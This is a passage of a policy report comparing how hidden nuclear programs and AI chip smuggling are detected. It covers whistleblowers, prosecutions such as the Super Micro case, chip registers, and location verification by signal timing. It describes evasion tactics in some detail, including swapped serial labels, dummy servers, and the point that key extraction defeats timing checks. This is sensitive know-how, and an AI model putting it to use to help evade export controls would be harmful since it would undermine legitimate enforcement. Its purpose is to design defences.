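Syria's reactor is a mixed case. Syria began building it near the Euphrates in about 2001, apparently with North Korean help. American officials later said that reports of a joint project in eastern Syria had prompted them to search satellite images of the area, where they found a large building they could not explain. They did not disclose the source of the reports. Syria had hidden the reactor's distinctive shape behind false walls and a false roof, and an unfinished reactor gives off no heat or radioactive gas.

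In 2007, photographs taken inside a building in Syria identified it as a suspected nuclear reactor. Israeli agents had reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer. If so, the lead did not require an informant inside the program. Israel bombed the site that September, and IAEA inspectors first reached the cleared ruins the following June. Their samples still contained uranium particles. Baker notes that the agency concluded several years after the bombing that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

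### How well treaty monitoring has worked

In 2023, Baker reviewed the whole public record of nuclear monitoring. The best results came from treaties between Washington and Moscow. Across the three with the most thorough checks (the INF Treaty, START I and New START), he found only one allegation of a serious secret breach, the 2014 US accusation that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring, especially by satellites and other remote instruments, was adequate in that case.

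These treaties suited verification by instruments because long-range missiles are big and have to be tested in flight. The two governments also told each other where their missiles were and accepted between 10 and 28 inspections a year, so satellites and inspectors were mostly used to check a list. Nuclear tests are even harder to hide because they shake the ground and can release radioactive particles. The global sensor network built to monitor for them detected all six of North Korea's tests.

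Under its older inspection agreements, the IAEA missed undeclared sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. It also overlooked weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. At declared plants, Baker knows of no state that tried to divert enough material for a bomb. According to the experts he cites, the negotiators of these agreements expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and doubted that most countries could build a complete fuel cycle on their own.

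A clean record is weak evidence that safeguards work when few states have tried to cheat. Only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons program while applying the IAEA's stronger rules, the Additional Protocol. Even under those rules, the agency reported for 2021 that it was still evaluating whether 60 of 132 countries had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Two mistakes about Iraq in 2002

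After 1991, American analysts knew they had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs, and a decade later they overestimated them. UN inspectors had left in December 1998, so analysts had little new evidence from the ground.

An Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans did not let American officers question him freely, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. Satellite images showed a wall across the route the vehicles supposedly took through one site, and analysts attributed it to Iraqi deception. Colin Powell presented the laboratories to the Security Council in February 2003. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made them up. Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist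 who had left Iraq in 1994, also described active weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

The other mistake was a misreading of physical evidence. In 2001 authorities in Jordan stopped a shipment of high-strength aluminum tubes, part of an Iraqi order for up to 60,000. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Energy Department disagreed because the tubes were too narrow, their walls were too thick, and their dimensions matched an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. Most US intelligence agencies sided with the CIA in October 2002. After returning to Iraq, IAEA inspectors visited the rocket factory and reported in March 2003 that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion agreed.

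Everyone had accurate measurements of the tubes, so better instruments would not have helped. Analysts who expected to find a weapons program discounted the image that contradicted Curveball and the specialists who doubted that the tubes were rotors. Inspections corrected the error about the tubes, but too late to change the decision to invade.

### First leads in twelve cases

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a first lead. In the table below, the first lead is the earliest publicly known information that gave an outside government, inspector or journalist reason to suspect the particular activity. A lead is human if a person who knew of the activity passed it on, even as documents, and technical if it came from an image, sample or other measurement. "Doubtful" means a different source may have come first, and "unknown" means the source has never become public. The table also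 gives the number of years from the start of the hidden activity to the first lead.

| Case | First lead | Confirmation | Years undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba–Kongsberg machines | Human: letter from a trading company's employee | Norwegian police inquiry | About 3 |
| Karni's switches | Human: anonymous tip | Tracked shipment, emails | Under 1 |
| ZTE's sales to Iran | Human: documents given to a reporter | Company lawyer, internal files | About 2 |
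| Khan's sales to Libya | Human, doubtful: agents, perhaps intercepts | Seized cargo | About 3 |
| Iraq's calutrons | Human, doubtful: defector, but planners already suspected Tarmiya | Photographs of the convoy, Iraq's declaration | 9 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Human, doubtful: defector, but satellite images had raised suspicion | Second defector, Yeltsin's admission | 14, or about 5 to the anthrax reports |
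| Krasnoyarsk radar | Technical: satellite image | Soviet admission | About 4 |
| North Korea's plutonium | Technical: samples | Incomplete, because North Korea refused access | 3 |
| Russia's cruise missile | Technical, doubtful: source not disclosed | None in public; Russia denies a breach | About 3 |
| Natanz | Unknown: exile group, perhaps given the information by a government | IAEA visit | About 2 |
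| Fordow | Unknown | Iran's letter, IAEA visit | Unknown |
| Syria's reactor | Unknown: reports that prompted a satellite search | Inside photographs, uranium particles | About 4 |

The first lead came from a human source in six of the twelve cases and from technical means in three, and its source is unknown in the other three. Excluding the doubtful codings leaves three human leads and two technical ones. If every doubtful or unknown case were human, the total would be ten. Insiders may therefore have provided the first lead in anywhere from a quarter to five-sixths of these cases, and "about half" is only the middle of that range.

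Some of these people also may not have been insiders. Of the three firm human leads, only the Toshiba letter came from someone known to have worked for a company in the deal. The other two sources remain anonymous, and either could have been a business rival.

All three firm human leads concern companies' exports, and in each case the informant could reach a foreign authority or a reporter. The two firm technical leads concern a building too big to hide and a material that inspectors physically held. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, the insiders who revealed the most came forward after 9 and 14 years. No documentary lead appears because the cases chosen are famous ones, while customs papers and bank reports start many routine export investigations that never become well known.

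### The cases that are missing

The table can include only programs that someone found. Because it omits any that neither insiders nor instruments exposed, nobody can tell which kind of source failed more often. It also leaves out some of the instruments' best results, since a government that knows satellites would see a large radar may decide not to build one.

Secrecy about sources could make the count of insider leads too low or too high. An intelligence service that learns of a site from an agent may let the credit go to an exile group or a satellite photograph, which would hide human leads. But trials and memoirs make informants public, while an analyst who spots an odd building usually stays anonymous.

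Baker gives reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed hidden. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which work best when others know about the weapons. Old programs have also come to light after changes of leadership, as in South Africa and Brazil. These reasons apply less well to illicit compute, because a company could train a forbidden AI model and profit from it without telling anyone how it was made.

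### Comparison with corporate fraud

Studies of fraud offer larger samples. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news items on each case to find who first exposed it. They set aside about a third of the cases, which had come out through the company's own governance. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 percent and short sellers, who bet on a share price falling, about 15 percent. The media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

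Their rule for assigning credit is as strict as the one used in the table. For instance, they credit the *Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition with exposing Enron, although the press called the Enron employee Sherron Watkins the whistleblower. They concede that some of the journalists and investors they credit may have had a secret tip from an employee, so 17 percent is probably too low.

Rewards clearly made employees more likely to expose fraud. They exposed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. This is among the better evidence for paying people who report illegal chip exports. However, 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

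The same economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, later estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, when its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. No comparable event has shown how many export violations go undetected.

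The largest current sample comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, whose members describe cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first revealed 43 percent of them, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips first revealed roughly 24 percent of all cases. Customers and vendors together supplied almost a third of the tips.

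Automated monitoring of transactions revealed only about 3 percent of the cases, but the typical fraud it exposed had lasted 7 months, compared with 12 months for one exposed by a tip. Organizations with a formal channel for tips caught fraud in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, though organizations that have such a channel may be better run in other ways.

The ACFE figures fit illicit compute poorly because they cover frauds against the employer. An employee who sees a colleague stealing can tell a manager, who has good reason to listen. Someone who learns that their employer is diverting AI chips has to report it outside the company, against the company's interest and perhaps their own. The alleged frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are a closer match because the company itself was accused. But their sample covers only large American firms watched by investors,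 regulators and reporters, and a small reseller in Malaysia has few such observers.

Neither sample allows a comparison of informants with satellites or chip signals, because no one uses satellites to look for accounting fraud. For chip exports by large companies, 17 percent is a reasonable starting guess for the share of cases that employees would expose without rewards. The healthcare figure suggests that rewards could raise that share substantially. Neither figure applies to a data center that a government is hiding, because the staff there would be in much the same position as Iraq's calutron engineers.

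## How smuggled AI chips have been discovered

Between 2024 and 2026, the United States, Singapore and Taiwan brought cases over AI chips bound for China. Prosecutors have explained in detail how the goods moved but disclosed much less about what first made them suspicious. The clearest accounts of a first lead involve an anonymous tip and a laboratory that took a chip apart.

### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

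American rules have barred TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for its clients, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's main alternatives to Nvidia's AI chips. It found a processor inside that TSMC had made. Chipmakers build transistors and wiring differently, so an expert with a powerful microscope can tell their chips apart.

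According to Reuters, TechInsights told TSMC about its discovery, and TSMC alerted the Commerce Department. The design matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS placed Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, about three months after the discovery.

This lead needed no informant or help from China, and any laboratory with another Ascend 910B could repeat the test. But it came late. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had already made almost three million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that most had probably gone to Huawei. TSMC was allowed to serve the customer that placed the order, and could not tell from the order alone where the chips would end up.

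Taking chips apart works for detecting illegal manufacturing, but it would reveal little about diversion, because an H100 in Shanghai has the same hardware as one in Texas. To show that someone smuggled a chip, investigators need its serial number and the matching sales records.

### The tip in Singapore

In late February 2025 Singapore's police and customs officers searched 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. K. Shanmugam, then the minister for home affairs and law, said an anonymous tip had prompted the inquiry. He said the servers came from the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro and probably contained Nvidia chips. Singapore companies had bought them and sent them on to Malaysia, he said, but he did not know whether they had gone further.

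Singapore says it has no duty to enforce American export law, and the fraud charges allowed it to act without doing so. Its prosecutors had to show that the men deceived the suppliers, but did not have to find the servers in China. The government has not revealed when the tip arrived or who sent it, so the source could have been an employee, a competitor or an unpaid business partner.

### The usual route

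American prosecutors describe a similar route each time. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a user who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirects the shipment to China. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) compares four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, in which prosecutors charged eleven people. The $974 million total combines payments received in one case with the value of goods in the others, so it is only a rough figure.

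The smallest case involved Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that had never completed a property sale. Prosecutors say its partners received $3.89 million from Chinese accounts and exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. In Houston, Hao Global bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, and prosecutors valued the trade at about $160 million. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the name of a nonexistent brand.

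The most recent American case is larger. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade, a computer company near Los Angeles. He is charged with smuggling, conspiracy to break export laws and conspiracy to launder money (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government.

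According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Malaysia. A co-conspirator later admitted to an official there that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. This admission and the payment records support the charges, but neither is known to have started the investigation.

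On August 24, 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager. According to EconoTimes, 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had allegedly entered China.

Checks at the first sale missed this smuggling because the breach usually happened later. A seller checks its customer against US blacklists and checks whether the declared destination needs a license. In the Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore, neither of which required a license at the time, according to prosecutors. The seller would also not have dealt with the broker who redirected the goods. When servers turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte could trace them to a Malaysian customer but said it did not know how they reached China.

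Some sellers could have identified suspicious buyers by checking their businesses. One buyer was a real estate company with no completed sales, which had no obvious use for AI chips, and another, Hao Global, had almost no assets or premises. Such checks would probably have exposed these two companies, but not an intermediary with real warehouses and a plausible need for servers.

### Super Micro's compliance staff

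The largest prosecution concerns that kind of intermediary. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California server manufacturer: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who managed its office in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

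*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the case, recounts that Super Micro's compliance team held shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

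The compliance staff therefore had a lead, but the executives they needed to persuade were allegedly part of the scheme. The public record does not show whether any of the staff contacted the government. Compliance employees in that position have a strong reason to go outside the company, although the proposed reward law would limit when they could collect an award.

Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the company was deceived. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to give prosecutors information and testimony on request. His cooperation could identify other participants, but it came well after investigators found the scheme.

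### What a count of 2,107 servers proved

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers held for Company-1. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

If the real servers cost about as much as those Lui allegedly ordered, roughly $280,000 each, 2,107 of them would have been worth almost $600 million. If each held the usual eight AI chips, the auditors counted housings for nearly 17,000 chips.

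The Commerce Department did its own inspection that December. A recording from December 18, the day before the inspection, shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto dummy servers and boxes. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

Prosecutors have not disclosed whether the Commerce inspectors realized at the time that the display was deceptive. The inspectors may already have suspected fraud, because charges followed only three months later. The most vivid evidence came from surveillance cameras, but it is unclear when or how investigators obtained the recordings.

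Counting boxes and reading labels can show that objects with the expected numbers were in a particular building on a particular day, but not that they are the exported servers, that they work or that they will stay there. For that, inspectors would need to pick servers at random, switch them on and read the identity stored in each chip. The copies could not have passed this test, regardless of their labels.

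Inspectors could also have asked for electricity bills. More than 2,000 of these servers would draw over 20 megawatts when running. Boxed servers draw no power, but hardware this expensive loses value quickly, so an owner would need a good explanation for leaving it unused. Checking the supposed data center's power supply would also have helped verify the leases.

Surprise also matters in inspections. The people in the recording knew that inspectors were coming and had time to prepare. But an American official has to arrange access to a foreign warehouse with the owner or the local government, which gives a smuggler some warning.

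Simple checks, such as looking for a customer at its listed address, still catch simple deceptions. In August 2025, US authorities arrested two people who ran a California company called ALX Solutions. Reuters reported that a 2023 invoice for about $28 million of H100s named a customer in Singapore, and that an American export control officer there could not find the customer at its listed address. End-use checks are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. One proposed way to make up for this is location verification, a technical check that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is.

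### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data center company in Singapore that investigators suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government has charged it.

In a joint statement on November 17, 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments said that Commerce had opened the Megaspeed investigation in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" revealed suspicious activity (Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month, American agents and Singapore police conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

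"Proactive monitoring" could refer to officials screening export data, to intelligence reports, or to follow-up on a tip. The statement leaves out what the agents found in June. It also gives no number or value for the chips involved, as 黃 (2026) points out in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List at that time.

The two departments do not usually comment on open investigations, but they made an exception because the case had become a political scandal. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

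### The cases compared

In the table, "months to action" is the time from the first lead to the first arrest, criminal charge or trade restriction by a government. It is unknown where officials have not disclosed when they received the lead.

| Case | First lead | Confirmation | Value | Months to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Huawei | Laboratory took apart a Huawei chip | Design matched Sophgo's order | Almost 3 million chips, by one estimate | About 3 |
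| Singapore arrests | Anonymous tip | Searches of 22 locations | $390 million | Not disclosed |
| Tampa, Janford Realtor | Not disclosed | Payments, intercepted shipment | $3.89 million in payments | Not disclosed |
| Houston, Hao Global | Not disclosed | Relabeled goods, guilty plea | About $160 million | Not disclosed |
| Super Micro | Not disclosed | Messages, surveillance video, guilty plea | $2.5 billion sold; at least $510 million diverted | Not disclosed |
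| Los Angeles, EarthMade | Not disclosed | Payments, co-conspirator's statement | More than $300 million | Not disclosed |
| Taiwan, Keelung | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 74 servers | Not disclosed |
| Megaspeed | Official monitoring of an unknown kind | None made public | About $2 billion bought; amount diverted unknown | At least 23, with no charges |

Of the eight cases, one clearly began with an informant and one with a technical examination. Depending on what the files on the other six contain, insiders and other informants could have supplied the first lead in one to seven cases. That range is too wide to show whether chip smuggling resembles the corporate frauds, 17 percent of which were exposed by employees.

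No government has credited a satellite, a power measurement or a signal from a chip with starting any of these investigations. This is weak evidence about how well these methods would work, because most of these chips carried no location check, and satellites cannot see what is in a crate. Once investigators had a suspect, they relied mainly on ordinary criminal evidence, such as payments, messages, recordings and people willing to talk.

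Liaw's trial may show how the Super Micro investigation started. Prosecutors often have to give the defense more information than they make public, but they can still ask a court to protect an informant's name.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

Analysts use several kinds of evidence to estimate how many chips have been smuggled. They collect reported deals and court cases, look at how many sellers in China offer banned chips and at what price, and compare chip sales to transit countries with the data centers there. Their estimates have wide ranges because they can't count smuggled chips directly and have to judge how many they have missed.

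In a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a range of roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million.

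Only a small share of chip smuggling seems to have reached court. The four American cases that Faisal added up total $974 million, which would buy about 31,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each. That is 5 percent of Epoch's middle estimate, or about 14 percent if everything Company-1 bought went to China. Both figures could be too low because newer chips supply more computing power per dollar.

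The comparison is also rough because analysts use known cases to estimate the total, so a large new prosecution can raise both the estimate and the share that investigators have caught. Even so, the estimate would have to be several times too high for American prosecutors to have dealt with most of the trade.

### The inquiries that stalled

Officials may have known about some of the missing cases and not pursued them. On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations of suspected chip smuggling. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) recounts the report, which relied on four people familiar with BIS's enforcement work.

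One source said BIS had "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies, and that officials cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official said. Dozens of inquiries "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. A former law enforcement official told CBS that the Super Micro case had started at Commerce, and that agents do not normally bring in a partner unless they are "really stopped up".

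A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered in cases "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS. Lutnick is due to testify to Congress about Nvidia on December 17.

The evidence for the allegations is substantial but incomplete. The sources are anonymous, at least one has left the government, and former officials may resent the people who replaced them. Outsiders cannot check the figure of 50 or 60, or know how many of those inquiries would have led to charges. But an earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), included similar complaints from former officials, and *The New York Times* separately described trouble in the Megaspeed case.

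Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes that account at length. The account concerns an email in which Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked investigators about Megaspeed and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Companies often speak to investigators about cases that involve them, but Teter's use of their superior's name alarmed the agents. According to the newspaper's sources, officials moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it from any suggestion of improper influence.

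The email does not prove that Kessler tried to help Megaspeed or Nvidia. Public Trust Tracker's timeline, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), includes a Commerce official's account that investigators declined to meet Nvidia and that Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Moving the case may have been a sensible precaution, but it interrupted an investigation that had begun in 2024, and more than a year later there were no charges.

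The Justice and Commerce departments defend the government by citing its overall record. They say prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump, and that export penalties have risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. The Super Micro case is a large one, but the penalty figure covers all kinds of export violation, so it is weak evidence about the Nvidia inquiries. If investigators did have to go to the FBI to make progress, some of the prosecutions would support their complaint.

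Foreign governments can face the same delay. In September 2025, Singapore asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed inquiry, and it says it received "limited information or assistance". Its police had already carried out the end-use check with American agents, but the records that could show who supplied the chips and what the seller knew were largely in the United States.

Each of these inquiries had a lead, but leads are useful only if someone investigates them. If BIS cannot or will not pursue the cases it has, more tips and better tracking would mainly add to its backlog. Delay also destroys evidence, because it gives smugglers time to move servers, replace labels and close companies. If nothing happens after an employee risks their job to report a shipment, they have little reason to do it again, and their colleagues may decide to keep quiet.

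## Tracking AI chips from the factory to the data center

In most of the smuggling cases, investigators identified a suspect and then looked for the chips. With a tracking system that recorded where every chip was supposed to be, a regulator could treat a missing chip as a lead, even without an informant.

Such a register is conceivable because few companies can make AI chips. TSMC manufactures the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that keep an AI processor supplied with data. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, then mounts the processor and memory on a shared base. The main exception is China, where SMIC makes processors for Huawei. A register run by the United States and its allies would miss those chips, and an international agreement would need China to let outsiders count them.

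*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

### The chain of custody

Chip companies sometimes used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is expensive, open to abuse and impractical for millions of chips. A modern chain of custody would use a record at each stage instead.

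Tracking would start with production. The factory would report how many working processors it had made and how many had failed testing, since diverted chips can easily be recorded as scrap. Memory makers' deliveries provide a second count. An H100 typically has five working stacks of memory, so a million H100s need about five million stacks. If the factory reported a million H100s but the memory makers had shipped enough stacks for 1.2 million, someone would have to explain the difference. However, counting does not reveal a customer ordering on behalf of a hidden buyer, as TSMC's work for Sophgo showed.

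The register would then need to link the serial number on each chip's label to the identity stored inside the chip and to the server that holds it. Labels alone are unreliable, as the hair dryer in the Super Micro case showed.

When chips are sold, the seller would record the buyer, its ultimate parent company, the license and the address where the chips will run. The record has to stay accurate after resale. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

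Goods in transit are the hardest to follow. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging stops being useful when someone unpacks the server.

When installing a chip, the operator would report its building and rack, and the chip would confirm its identity electronically when it first came online. The regulator could set a deadline for this. With a deadline, Company-1 would have had to explain why servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars had never been switched on.

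Later inspections need to test only a sample of the servers. Suppose an owner has replaced 10 percent of 2,000 servers with dummies. Inspectors who test 30 servers chosen at random have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If the owner has replaced only 50 servers, the chance falls to about 53 percent. Sampling therefore catches most large thefts but often misses small ones, unless inspectors return frequently.

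The last record covers disposal, because chips fail and owners sell old ones. Unless it includes proof of destruction or names the new owner, anyone could divert a chip by reporting it broken. A register that begins today would also omit the millions of chips already sold.

### Timing a chip's reply

The register shows where a chip should be, and location verification tests whether it is there. The leading method works in four steps:

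1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, so that no one can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which only that key could have produced, and measures how long the reply took.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

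Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometers of the sender. Light in optical fiber is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometers. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, since a smuggler might use a radio link, and radio signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

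An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. Mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out the mainland. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. The test is harder near borders, as in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from China. A server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

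IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only location verification is feasible and relatively cheap, and works better alongside a central chip registry. GPS is more precise but easier to fake.

The method depends on each chip's key staying secret. If the key never leaves the chip, a decoy computer in Malaysia cannot answer for a chip in China, because forwarding each question and waiting for the reply takes too long. If someone extracts the key, the decoy can answer by itself. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem. Stealing one key hides only one chip, but a design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line could hide thousands.

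Even an accurate reply to a location check shows where the chip is but not who is renting it. A missing reply is ambiguous because the chip may be in China, broken, switched off or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security.

CSET compared the methods on whether a regulator can verify the result and on how accurate, secure and repeatable each method is. It preferred timed replies, followed by physical inspections when results are suspicious, to video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for checking. It expects timing to be cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. But it warns that the shortcomings are serious and have had too little attention. It expects the system mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs.

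### Checking work inside a declared data center

When an owner has declared a data center, inspectors can enter it and check much more than its location. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors could start doing this immediately if they had access. They could also put seals on server cabinets, as the IAEA does on nuclear material, although technicians would have to break the seals whenever they replaced a failed part.

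It is much harder to establish what the chips are doing. Power records can reveal that chips were running when the operator said they were idle. They are less useful for telling a forbidden training run from permitted work, because a determined state could disguise one as the other. Network records help because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips on this basis. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast links within each group but only enough outside bandwidth for text.

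Another approach is compute accounting, in which the operator lists every job and inspectors check that the jobs add up to the chips' total capacity. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of them, 360,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. Whether that gap matters depends on the rule being enforced and on how many other sites have a similar gap.

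Inspectors can check a listed job by rerunning part of it. The operator would save snapshots of a model during training, and the inspectors would pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training from the first and see whether they reached the second. They would need the operator's code and data, which are valuable secrets, so the rerun would have to take place on computers that both sides trust not to leak them. No such facility yet exists for this purpose.

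### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these tools into six layers, which they consider largely independent. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. The table shows which gap each layer fills. The timing entries combine Baker and colleagues' judgment of how ready each layer is with Scher and Thiergart's estimate for one device.

| Layer | Weakness it covers | What defeats it | Time to build |
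|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Rough estimates from outside measurements | A supplier that tampers with the design | Probably the longest: new designs, then replacement of insecure chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Chips whose own security no one trusts | Data that bypasses the tap | Under two years for one device, then installation |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Work that the operator leaves off its list | Code and data designed to fool the reruns | Unclear: several technical problems unsolved |
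| Whistleblowers | Chips and sites that carry no device | A few loyal accomplices | Short: no new technology |
| Staff interviews | Employees who would not volunteer information | People who lie well | Short, once inspectors have access |
| National intelligence | A state that refuses access | Other governments' inability to check the claims | Already exists |

One proposed device is a secure processor attached to an AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Those two years would start only when someone funds the work, and Baker and colleagues still listed the design of suitable network taps as an open task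 in 2025.

The layers are less independent than they look when chips are missing from the register. Taps and power meters monitor only the machines they are attached to, so a hidden site would evade both, and detecting it would depend mostly on the human layers.

### The Chip Security Act

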